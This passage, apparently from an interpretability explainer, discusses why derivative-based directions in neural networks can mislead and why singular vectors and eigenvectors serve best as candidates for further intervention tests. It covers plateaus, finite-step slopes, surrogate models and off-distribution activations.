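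Higher-order derivatives can reveal interactions, as in the product example in the section on curvature, but they don't solve the problem of plateaus. If f is exactly flat around an input, all its derivatives there are zero. If f is nearly flat there, its first and second derivatives can still greatly underestimate changes farther away. For example, the sigmoid function rises by about 0.5 between −10 and 0, but its first and second derivatives at −10 together predict a rise of only 0.003.

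Measuring the output after a finite step avoids both problems, but the result depends on the step's length, and one can't test every direction. Yue and Ökten replace each derivative in C with a slope between two sampled inputs, which can detect a switch if the inputs fall on opposite sides of it. An output that jumps between constant values, such as a class label, has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) covers fitting a smooth substitute model and differentiating that instead, though the accuracy of the resulting directions depends on how well the substitute fits.

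A long step inside a network can also produce activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often do this. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can trigger pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, in which case a large effect doesn't show how the network normally behaves.

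For these reasons, singular vectors and eigenvectors work best as candidates for further tests. They take little compute to find, and Ayyub and Strand's results suggest that the top ones often have strong effects at useful step lengths. But the candidates should also include directions from other sources, because testing only the top eigenvectors misses any direction that ranks near zero by derivative. For example, Gupta and colleagues compared activations for early and late times, without computing any derivatives, to find the direction that changed the predicted hour.
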